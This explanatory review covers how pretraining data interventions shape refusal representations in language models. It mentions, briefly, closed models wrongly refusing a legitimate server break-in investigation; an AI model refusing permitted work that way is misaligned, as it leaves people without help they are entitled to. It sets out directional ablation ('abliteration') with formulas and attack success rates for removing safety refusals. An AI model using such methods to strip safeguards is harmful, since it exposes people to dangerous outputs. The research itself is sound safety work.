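# How Pretraining Data Interventions Shape Where Safety Behaviour Sits in Language Model Representations

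## Background: training data, internal representations and the refusal direction

A pretraining data intervention is a change to the text a language model first learns from, intended to make the finished model safer. Developers can remove harmful documents, rewrite them, tag them, or add dialogues in which someone asks for something harmful and gets a refusal. Most studies of these changes measure how often the model refuses and how often it complies. A smaller and newer group of studies examines the numbers a model computes while it processes a request, to find where they represent the safe behaviour.

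Two models may refuse the same requests, yet one loses the behaviour after a single small edit to its internal computations while the other keeps most of it. Safety is concentrated in the first model, where removing one direction from its internal space disables the behaviour, and spread in the second, where several independent features each sustain it. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) asked whether pretraining text can explain the difference, and compared versions of one 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on different data. They hypothesised that if training mainly teaches the wording of refusals, harmful requests will line up along one compact axis, and deleting that axis will remove the behaviour. If the data ties harm to many other features, more of the behaviour should remain.

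### Pretraining and post-training

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that define it) to improve these predictions on a large body of text, trillions of tokens for current systems. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Instruction tuning trains it on example conversations, preference training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters preferred, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that score well. An ordinary chat model learns to refuse requests largely during post-training.

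One reason to study pretraining is that models acquire most of their core knowledge during it, and developers find it hard to remove that knowledge later, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. An experiment in *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides another. The researchers pretrained some models on ordinary web text and others on text with safety interventions, then put all of them through instruction tuning that included safety examples. The models then looked about equally safe. Next, the researchers trained them a little further on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful. The attack success rate (the share of harmful requests with which a model complies) nearly quadrupled in the models with ordinary pretraining but rose only slightly in the safety-pretrained models.

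Post-training had hidden a difference caused by the pretraining text. The experiment cannot show where in the model that difference lies, because further training changes many weights at once.

### Activations, directions and superposition

Current language models are mostly transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, that at first represents only that token. Each layer reads the vector, brings in information from earlier positions, computes something, and adds the result back to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is called an activation. The model computes its prediction from the last activation. Because all the layers read from and write to the same stream, editing it can affect all later computation.

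Researchers often assume that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, and that the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. In the classic example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that this encoding suits neural networks because a layer can pick out a direction in a single step. The encoding would also make models easier to edit, since if a behaviour depends on one direction, subtracting that direction should remove the behaviour and leave the rest of the model mostly unchanged.

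A model has many more concepts to represent than its internal space has dimensions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but a high-dimensional space also has a vast number of directions that are almost perpendicular. Using these to fit in the extra concepts is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping directions cause interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Rare features are seldom active together,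 so packing them this way causes little interference.

Developers control how often a concept appears in the training data, and this frequency can affect how a model represents it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, gives the general rule that frequent or important features tend to receive cleaner directions, while overlap between rare or unimportant ones does less harm to performance. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to pretraining. They proposed that a concept made scarce by filtering will overlap more with unrelated concepts, so editing it would damage other abilities. They wanted a clean direction for toxicity because it would help developers suppress toxicity. By the same reasoning, a clean direction for refusal would help anyone who wants to suppress refusal. Applying results from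 toy networks to language models requires separate evidence, and Elhage and colleagues themselves thought it very unclear what would generalise.

### The refusal direction

By 2024 researchers knew that further training on harmful examples could remove a chat model's refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a much smaller change was enough. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction in the activations that controlled whether the model refused. This direction separated activations on harmful instructions from those on harmless ones.

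The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. After directional ablation, which subtracts from every activation its component along the direction, refusals fell and the models produced unsafe text, which shows that refusal depends on the direction. The researchers also added the direction while the models processed harmless instructions. The models began to refuse those, which shows that the direction is enough to cause refusal. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

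The edit had little effect on most of the models' other abilities. On three standard tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K), the largest model in each family stayed within 1.5 points of its original score. However, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. This may be because TruthfulQA asks about misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

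The measured effect of the edit can depend on the test conditions. On HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 models complied with only 4 to 23 per cent of requests with the developer's default instructions before each one, and 61 to 80 per cent without them. The edited Qwen models complied with 75 to 84 per cent either way. A comparison between two models therefore means little unless both were tested under the same conditions.

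Arditi and colleagues described their finding as an existence proof and left open what the direction represents, which might be refusal, harm or danger. Later work also suggests that calling it a "single" direction was too strong. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several independent refusal directions in newer models, and whole cones of directions that all control refusal. Having many such directions may not make a model safer than having one, because one of their criteria for a direction was that removing it makes the model answer harmful prompts. A model would be more robust if it kept refusing after a direction was removed.

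In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sorts of refusal, from declining to write hate speech to declining a question too vague to answer. The directions for these refusals differed, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean identical, 0 perpendicular), but adding any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. Removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse, while the models still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. The 2024 result therefore holds in a narrower form. In the chat models that researchers have examined, removing a single direction often seriously weakens safety-related refusal, but it does not eliminate every kind of refusal.

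### Recognising harm and declining the request

When a model refuses a harmful request, in principle its activations represent the request as harmful, and a later computation turns that representation into a refusal. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found could have belonged to either step.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the representations of harmfulness and refusal in three chat models of seven or eight billion parameters. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the fixed template text that follows it, just before the answer begins. Harmfulness and refusal could be told apart in cases where a model made a mistake, by accepting a harmful instruction or refusing a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, so most accepted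 harmful requests were close to the other harmful requests. At the end of the template, activations grouped by whether the model refused, so accepted harmful requests were close to the harmless ones. Directions computed at the two points barely overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Grouping shows only a correlation, so the researchers added a causal test. They followed a harmless instruction with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" or "No", and normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to flip the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If both directions encoded harmfulness, both should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly". A one-word "No" is a weak proxy for a real refusal, but the different effects are hard to explain if the two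 directions are the same.

The separation between harmfulness and refusal persists under attack. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but their measured "belief" that the requests were harmful hardly changed. This belief is a geometric score of whether an activation lies nearer the harmful cluster or the harmless one. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal, also lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal in place. Persuasive rewording sometimes moved the harmfulness score as well. The harmfulness direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did.

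The distinction between recognising harm and refusing is important in research on pretraining data. A linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether a concept can be read from activations, may show that a model separates harmful from harmless text very well. This is evidence that the model recognises harm, but it does not establish that the model will refuse, much less that it will keep refusing after an edit.

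### Four changes to the pretraining text

Maini and colleagues combined four main types of intervention. Filtering removes documents that a classifier rates as harmful. Rephrasing keeps the information in a harmful document but rewrites it in a context that explains the danger. Harmfulness tags leave harmful text in the corpus and mark it with a special token. Refusal dialogues pair a harmful request with a polite refusal and a reason. Maini and colleagues also turned such dialogues into moral education texts in the style of web articles.

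Filtering, rephrasing and tags change how much harmful text the model is trained on and in what context, so they might be expected to act mainly on recognition, while dialogues might act more directly on declining. This needs to be tested against the model's representations. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering can build a durable safeguard when it removes the text of an entire scientific or engineering domain, but not when it targets simpler propensities, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests. A plausible explanation is that an attacker can suppress a tendency to refuse with a small edit, but cannot so easily supply knowledge that the model never learned.

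### Why open weights make the question practical

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can screen the text users send and receive, watch for misuse, and withdraw a model that goes wrong. In 2025, for example, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, can do none of this once copies are in circulation. Casper and colleagues point out that users can switch off any external filter, retrain the model, or change it in other ways. Any protection that remains has to be in the weights, so it matters how it is arranged there.

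Directional ablation of the refusal direction, often called abliteration, is already common. In October 2026, CBS News reported on a test of more than 130 models by Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit (*Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*). Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 on the group's safety benchmark before abliteration, and an abliterated version scored about 3. Every abliterated model in the test failed. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), open models were less than a year behind the leading closed models.

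These benchmark figures measure whether models comply with requests, not whether anyone could act on the answers to cause harm. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face objected to equating "abliterated" with "harmful", because refusals also block legitimate work. He gave the example of Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in to its servers. Advanced closed models mistook the inquiry for an attack and refused to help, so the company turned to open-weight models.

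There is also a limit to what pretraining data could achieve. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make tampering take a lot of work. At present, removing a single direction from the internal representations of many open chat models is enough to undo their safeguards.

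## How concentration and spread are measured

Researchers compare models trained on different text by computing the same measures for each one. In directional ablation, they remove a direction, usually the difference-in-means direction, and record how the model's refusals change. Probe separability, entanglement and stable rank describe the activations of an unedited model. These geometric measures take little compute, but they often fail to predict how a model will behave after an edit.

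### The difference-in-means direction

The usual estimate of the refusal direction starts from two sets of prompts, one harmful and one harmless. The researcher records the activation for each prompt at one layer and one token position, usually the last token before the answer begins, and averages within each set. If *m* is the average for the harmful prompts and *b* the average for the harmless ones, then

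d = m − b  and  r = d / ‖d‖,

where ‖d‖ is the length of *d*. The vector *r* has length 1 and serves as the estimated refusal direction.

Any average difference between the two sets of prompts goes into *d*, whether or not it relates to refusal. If the harmful prompts were mostly about weapons and the harmless ones mostly about cooking, part of *d* would encode that difference in topic. Matching the prompts reduces this problem. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and a format. Two prompts in each set call for a refusal, one because the request is unsafe and the other because the model could not know the answer, for instance when the question is about a fictional person. The other two are minimally edited versions of these that a model should answer. Subtracting each edited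 prompt's activation from its original's cancels most of the topic's contribution.

The formula also returns a direction for every model, even when that direction does not control refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, applied it to checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, from the base model to the finished assistant. The base model seldom refused, and removing its estimated direction made almost no difference. Removal had a clear effect from the first stage of post-training onwards. Showing that *r* controls refusal therefore requires removing it and counting the refusals.

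### Directional ablation and the refusal gap

Directional ablation replaces every activation *h* with

h′ = h − (h · r) r.

The dot product h · r measures how far *h* extends along *r*. The formula subtracts exactly that much, so h′ · r = 0, and the components of *h* perpendicular to *r* stay the same. The refusal gap is

refusal gap = refusal rate before ablation − refusal rate after ablation,

with both rates taken on the same harmful requests. A large gap is direct evidence of concentration.

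A small gap is harder to interpret. The gap cannot exceed the refusal rate before ablation, so a model that seldom refused will have a small one whatever its geometry. Readers therefore need the refusal rates before and after ablation as well as the gap. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3 7B, and the refusal rate in the test fell from 25 per cent to zero. The gap was only 25 points, although the model no longer refused at all. A model that fell from 100 per cent to 60 would have a larger gap but keep far more of its refusals.

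A large gap can mislead too, since a damaged model also stops refusing. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a removal as successful only if the answer was coherent and no longer a refusal. In Qwen2.5 3B, removing three or five dimensions instead of one began to garble the answers and lowered the success score.

Another check is to remove random directions. If removing one has as much effect as removing *r*, then *r* is not special. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, tried this on the Qwen3 family of reasoning models. Removing even ten random directions did not change refusal rates in the 8 and 14 billion parameter models, but in the 1.7 billion parameter model the attack success rate rose from 22 to 45 per cent. The Safety Pretraining models also have 1.7 billion parameters,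 so this control matters for experiments on them.

Refusals are also hard to count. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) searched the answers for 15 keywords typical of refusals, and on Llama a language model judge agreed with every result. Winninger considers simple keyword rules inadequate but warns that rewording a judge's instructions can change its scores. Some answers can't be graded at all. Winninger's example is a model that agrees to explain how to make a bomb but gives soap as the main ingredient.

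### Linear-probe separability

A linear probe gives each activation *h* a score, *w* · *h* + *c*, with the weights *w* and the constant *c* fitted to labelled examples. The probe's AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

Activations have thousands of dimensions, and many experiments use only a few hundred prompts, so a probe can fit almost any labelling of its training prompts. Researchers therefore test the probe on prompts left out of its training. They can also compare it with a probe trained on shuffled labels, as Son and colleagues did. Their probe for what safety refusals and knowledge refusals share beat the shuffled version by about 0.45 AUC, while their probe for what is specific to each type beat it by only about 0.11.

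The choice of labels determines what a probe can detect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gave wrong answers and refusals the same label, so a probe that seemed to detect whether the model knew the answer might only have been detecting refusal. The study repeated the test on Llama 3.2 3B without the refusals. On one set of trivia questions, the probe's lead over a baseline that used only the prompt text fell from 24.9 to 20.8 percentage points, so most of the signal did concern correctness.

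Even a very high AUC does not show that refusal uses the information the probe detects. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for moral content on 25 successive checkpoints of OLMo-3 from pretraining and post-training, and every probe reached 100 per cent accuracy. Removing the refusal direction stopped the model from refusing anything in the test, but probe accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the model's moral judgements hardly changed. A further experiment, which swapped parts of the activations between matched requests, indicated that about three-quarters of what drives refusal in OLMo-3 lies outside the moral subspace. That experiment covered one model and 42 pairs of requests, however, and in Llama refusal drew on moral content more broadly.

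How well harmfulness can be read from a model's representations varies among models. Zhao and colleagues turned their harmfulness score into a classifier and applied it to harmful requests that the models had accepted. It flagged 94 per cent of these requests in Llama 2, but only 59 per cent in Llama 3 and 55 per cent in Qwen2.

### Entanglement

Entanglement measures how closely one feature's direction lines up with its nearest neighbour. For features with unit directions v₁, v₂ and so on, Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as

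Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j.

For unit vectors, the dot product is the cosine similarity. The absolute value is needed because two opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, are as entangled as two identical ones. In both cases, editing one direction changes the other.

Three directions in a plane, spaced evenly at 120 degrees, each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move together, the third can become perpendicular to both. Its entanglement falls towards 0 while theirs climbs towards 1. When there are more features than dimensions, some overlap is unavoidable. For N features in D dimensions, the largest entanglement must be at least

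√((N − D) / ((N − 1) D)).

The bound is 0.43 for 12 features in four dimensions, as in a toy experiment by Li and colleagues. In a real language model, nobody knows the number of features, N. The bound would also be of little use there, since in a space of 2,048 dimensions it never exceeds about 0.022, however many features the model has. A researcher can only compare a direction with a chosen list of others, and adding directions to the list can raise the measured entanglement but never lower it.

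Low entanglement makes a clean edit easier, including a clean removal of refusal. It cannot establish whether refusal depends on the direction at all.

Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. At a single layer, removing one leaves the component along the other unchanged, but later layers compute nonlinear functions of their whole input, so the removal can change that component there. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer considered.

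### Stable rank

The difference in means averages all the harmful prompts together. Stable rank keeps them apart. Subtract the harmless average *b* from the activation for each harmful prompt, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix. Then

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²,

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values, in descending order. Each one measures how much of the matrix lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The numerator is the squared Frobenius norm, which is the sum of the squares of all the entries. If every row points the same way, only σ₁ is above zero and the stable rank is 1. If the rows divide equally among *k* perpendicular directions, it is *k*. The average row is m − b, the difference-in-means vector.

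On seven sets of harmful prompts, Labunets found stable ranks of about 1 to 3 in the finished OLMo 2 1B model. These values are low, since 60 prompts in each matrix allow a stable rank of up to 60, so the shifts were close to parallel.

Rank measures depend heavily on how the researcher builds the matrix. Nakamura used a related matrix, whose rows are the differences between a chat model's activations and its base model's on the same harmful prompts. Nakamura measured its effective rank, here the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture 95 per cent of the sum of squares. For three models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, the effective rank was between 12 and 17, out of at least 3,584 dimensions. It rose to between 76 and 80 when Nakamura first subtracted the average row. Most of the apparent concentration therefore came from one shift common to all the prompts, and the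 rows varied considerably around it. Stable rank centres on the benign mean, which leaves that common shift in.

Giving the chat model its usual template and the base model plain text also inflated the effective rank two- to fourfold. A low effective rank is not unusual, since contrasts unrelated to safety, such as English against French, gave ranks only about two to three times higher in the same models.

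A direction with a large singular value does not necessarily matter for refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the first singular direction lowered the refusal rate from 97 to 84 per cent, but with the second removed the rate was 99 per cent. Removing the top three lowered the refusal rate from 99 per cent to zero in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 96 to 54 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 97 to 80 per cent in Llama. Removing three random directions left the refusal rate at 94 per cent or above in every model, so the top three mattered more than chance in all of them, but the rank alone would not have predicted how much.

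### An example in three dimensions

Suppose activations have only three dimensions and every harmless prompt leaves them at (0, 0, 0). In model A, every harmful prompt shifts them to (6, 0, 0). All the rows of the matrix are identical, so the stable rank is 1. The difference-in-means direction is (1, 0, 0), and removing it returns the activations for every harmful prompt to (0, 0, 0). Later layers then cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

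In model B, a third of the harmful prompts shift activations to (6, 0, 0), a third to (0, 6, 0) and a third to (0, 0, 6). The rows divide equally among three perpendicular directions, so the stable rank is 3. The average shift is (2, 2, 2), so *r* is (1, 1, 1)/√3. For a prompt at (6, 0, 0), the dot product h · r is 6/√3, and the projection (h · r) r is (2, 2, 2). Ablation subtracts this projection, leaving (4, −2, −2) for the first group, and (−2, 4, −2) and (−2, −2, 4) for the other two.

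Whether model B still refuses after ablation depends on its later layers. If they add the three coordinates and refuse when the total exceeds 3, the model stops refusing, because ablation lowers the total from 6 to 0. If they refuse when any single coordinate exceeds 3, the remaining 4 is enough, and the model refuses everything it refused before. With a threshold of 5, ablation would have stopped this version from refusing too. Spread protects model B only if later layers read the three features separately and ablation leaves enough of each.

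A probe would not have revealed any of this, because before ablation the sum of the coordinates separates harmful from harmless prompts perfectly in both models (AUC of 1). Measuring entanglement would not have either, because the three features of model B are perpendicular to one another whichever rule the later layers follow. A model can have high separability, low entanglement or causal concentration without having the others.

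A linear probe can fail to separate harmful from harmless prompts even when the model still refuses the harmful ones. After ablation, the three harmful groups in model B surround the point where the harmless prompts sit, so no linear score can rank all three above it. The best linear probe ranks two groups above the harmless prompts and one below, for an AUC of 0.67, while a model that checks each coordinate still refuses every harmful request.

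Nakamura produced a similar contrast in a very small network trained to give a fixed safe output for one region of its inputs. Two versions had the same effective rank, about 40 per cent of the network's 128 dimensions. One still followed the safety rule in every test case after losing its top 80 directions, while the other followed it in only 10 per cent of cases after losing its top 40.

### Is refusal one-dimensional?

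The claim that refusal is one-dimensional can mean that removing one direction is enough to disable refusal, or that only one direction has this effect when removed. The first can be true when the second is false, and part of the dispute comes from confusing the two.

Wollschläger and colleagues argued that more than one direction can control refusal. They looked for cones, each consisting of all the combinations, with no negative coefficients, of a few perpendicular directions. Every direction in a cone had to cause refusal when added and disable it when removed. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The evidence is weaker for cones with more dimensions, because more of the 256 directions they sampled from each one worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

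In a third toy model, model C, removing any one of three perpendicular directions is enough to stop refusal. Every harmful prompt shifts activations to (6, 6, 6), and later layers refuse only when all three coordinates exceed 3. Removing the first axis leaves (0, 6, 6), so the model complies. Removing either of the other axes has the same effect, as does removing any direction that has no negative coordinates. Model C resembles the cones only for removal, since adding one axis to a harmless prompt's activations would not trigger a refusal.

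The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are better evidence of spread than the cones. These directions were representationally independent of one another and of the difference-in-means direction. Each worked better than a random vector, although those found later worked less well than those found earlier. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together made the attack steadily more successful, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction alone. Combining difference-in-means directions from several layers did not produce a similar gain. At least some parts of the refusal mechanism therefore seem to work separately.

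Wang and colleagues define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions at which control over refusal stops improving, both when adding the directions and when removing them. For safety refusals, it was one in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. Different extraction methods gave distinct directions with comparable control, which fits both Arditi and colleagues' original result and the finding of several refusal directions.

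General refusals were harder to control than safety refusals. When the researchers instructed the models to refuse every request, removing even five dimensions had little effect in Llama and garbled the answers in Qwen. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers derived the safety directions from contrasting prompts and the general ones from contrasting responses. But the safety directions also did little to suppress general refusals, so the two kinds of refusal probably differ.

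This agrees with Joad and colleagues, who found that 11 refusal directions differed in geometry but had similar effects when added, and that many non-safety refusals survived the removal of the safety direction. At the strengths in their main comparison, most directions pushed refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts close to 100 per cent, so differences between them would be hard to see. They report the same trade-off at lower strengths, though a few directions, such as the one for incomplete requests, had a weaker effect in some models. The directions did differ in the style of refusal they produced. Those from requests that treat the model as a person produced answers about not being human, and those from unsupported requests produced answers about what was impossible.

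Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to explain why such different directions act alike. These auxiliary networks rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A small core of features appeared in all the categories of refusal, while many others appeared in only one or a few. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of features, many of which they share.

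Son and colleagues also found a large overlap between the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals. With their matched prompts, cosine similarities were 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the directions were most similar. But the two were not interchangeable. A probe trained on safety refusals classified knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, while one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50.

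Winninger presents the strongest challenge to the claim that removing one direction is enough to stop refusals. The method extracts several refusal directions at once by finding where a trained classifier's output for a prompt changes fastest. In Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate was 77 per cent after removing the first direction, 75 per cent after removing three, and 96 per cent after removing five. Removing one direction stopped most refusals, but some stopped only when five were removed.

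The random-direction controls make it unlikely that general damage explains such results in the larger models. It is less clear what the extra directions represent. When Winninger added them to harmless prompts in Qwen3 8B, the second caused some refusals but soon produced nonsense, and the third, fourth and fifth had little or no effect. They may carry something that is necessary for refusal but not sufficient to cause it. Winninger does not rule out an implementation mistake.

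### Spread, or a poor estimate?

An ablation experiment tests one estimated direction, and the estimate may be wrong. In model A, all harmful prompts sit at (6, 0, 0). If a researcher estimates the direction as (0.6, 0.8, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0), removing it moves these prompts to (3.84, −2.88, 0). If later layers trigger refusal when the first coordinate exceeds 3, the model still refuses every harmful prompt. The refusal gap is then zero, even though the model's safety is as concentrated as it could be.

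Real experiments come close to this. Joad and colleagues estimated directions from single categories of refusal and from a mixture of all 11, then removed each direction and counted how many refusals on the same pool of harmful prompts became answers.

| Model | Directions from one category | Direction from all categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 1 to 74 per cent | 87 per cent |
| Llama 3 8B | 14 to 39 per cent | 70 per cent |
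| Gemma 2 9B | 0 to 14 per cent | 81 per cent |

Someone who tested only the single-category directions on Gemma would have concluded that its refusals were spread. Removing Gemma's main safety direction ended fewer than 2 per cent of refusals in this pool, which is puzzling because Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction makes safety refusals collapse. The pool's mix of prompts may explain part of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it, since about half the categories concern safety or content policy.

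Other comparisons support this. In Qwen2.5 7B, the attack success rate was 77 per cent with Winninger's first direction and 65 per cent with the difference-in-means direction. Wollschläger and colleagues report that for many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most of the difference-in-means directions they estimated could not be removed without excessive side effects. A training method that only makes the refusal direction harder to estimate could therefore appear to spread safety behaviour.

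Failed removals are stronger evidence when the researcher has tried directions from several sets of prompts, including mixed ones, and has removed more than one direction at a time. Even then, the search may have missed something. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised directions for their effect on refusal, but could not rule out that other regions of activation space also control it.

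## The Safety Pretraining models and how they behave

To trace a difference in geometry to the pretraining text, researchers need models that differ in little else. Pretraining is expensive, so such sets of models are rare, and most of the evidence comes from one set. Maini and colleagues trained these models with the architecture and training settings of SmolLM2, a family of small open models. Each has 1.7 billion parameters, 24 layers and 2,048-dimensional activations, and was trained on about 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks.

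The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of interventions they wanted to compare. They trained the first on the raw text and the second only on text that their classifiers rated completely safe. Each later model used the previous model's training data with one addition. The additions were, in order, rephrased versions of moderately harmful documents, refusal dialogues based on the most harmful ones, moral education texts, and harmfulness tags.

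### The safety score

Safety Pretraining scored each document from 0 to 5. It left documents that scored 0 unchanged, rephrased those that scored 1 to 3, and used those that scored 4 or 5 as material for refusal dialogues.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model of the GPT-4 generation, first scored a sample of web pages against a written rubric. A page suitable for every audience, including children, scores 0. Mild profanity scores 1, and casual medical or financial advice without a disclaimer scores 2. Stereotypes and non-graphic sexual content score 3, extremist beliefs and detailed references to illegal activities score 4, and violent threats or instructions for illegal acts score 5. A page that fits several levels gets the highest one.

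Two cheaper classifiers then scored the full corpus. One was an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, fine-tuned on about 10,000 labelled examples to predict the score. The other was Qwen 2.5 7B, a general language model given the same rubric as GPT-4o-mini. Maini and colleagues kept the higher of the two scores because they considered it worse to miss unsafe text than to flag safe text. The combined classifier therefore gave many harmless pages a score above 0. Some of the models they rejected also scored harmless pages too high. One gave a page of Christmas worksheets for young children a 3 for "illegal activity", and another gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses.

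Besides dangerous text, the score-0 corpus excludes swearing, amateur financial advice and an unknown number of harmless pages, so training a model on it does not isolate the effect of removing harmful knowledge.

### Shared post-training and the main test

All the models went through instruction tuning on the same mix of ordinary conversations and two public safety datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Roughly a tenth of the mix was refusal training. For the tagged models, the mix also included some tagged examples so that they would keep using the tag.

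Maini and colleagues deliberately included the refusals to test what safety pretraining adds to normal safety training, which is a harder test than comparing it with no safety training at all. But this choice makes the models' internals harder to study. Every finished model learned to refuse from the same examples, so a refusal direction found in one of them could come from pretraining, instruction tuning or both.

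The main test measures what safety behaviour remains after benign fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned each finished model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then gave it harmful requests from four public benchmarks. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by mostly the same team, describes the procedure in more detail. The fine-tuning is a single pass through the data. With ordinary decoding, the model writes up to 256 tokens per answer, and the reported rate averages five samples. A separate classifier labels each answer as a success or not, and vague or very short answers do not count as successes.

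| Pretraining text | ASR after GSM8K fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8 per cent |
| Score-0 text only | 43.8 per cent |
| Score-0 and rephrased text | 33.6 per cent |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 per cent |
| The same, plus moral education texts | 20.0 per cent |
| The same, plus harmfulness tags and tag-aware decoding | about 8 per cent |

The 20.0 per cent figure comes from the text of the paper. Maini and colleagues' chart gives 23.0 per cent for the same model, as does a second chart for safety pretraining without tag-aware decoding, so 23.0 is probably correct. Moral education brought the rate to its lowest point before tags, but it lowered the rate by at most 5.1 points, and by only 2.1 if the charts are correct. Refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5 points, and rephrased text by 10.2 points compared with score-0 text alone. The paper nevertheless says that moral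 education brought the largest gain.

Each model builds on the one before, so the measured effect of each step depends on the order. The table cannot show what refusal dialogues would achieve without rephrased text, or how much moral education would add if it came first. The last row is even harder to interpret because it changes both the training text and how the model generates answers. Tag-aware decoding, called SafeBeam, discards candidate continuations that the model predicts are likely to lead to the tag.

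Surprisingly, the model trained only on safe text did worse than the one trained on everything. Maini and colleagues explain that a model that has never seen unsafe material cannot learn how to respond to it. But the difference is only five points, and two models pretrained on identical text can differ somewhat by chance. Averaging over five samples of each answer does not remove this variation between models. That would take several pretraining runs per corpus. Sam and colleagues provide some further support. They found that under ordinary decoding, training on safe text throughout produced the least safe base model of the four schedules they compared. However, their study shares its data and most of its authors with the first, so it is not an independent replication.

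### Before and after instruction tuning

The researchers also tested the models at earlier stages. For the base models, they rewrote harmful requests as the openings of texts and checked whether the models continued them harmfully.

| Model | Base model | After instruction tuning | After GSM8K fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1 per cent | 1.6 per cent | 38.8 per cent |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8 per cent | 0.7 per cent | 23.0 per cent |
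| Safety pretraining with tag-aware decoding | 11.6 per cent | 0.0 per cent | 8.3 per cent |

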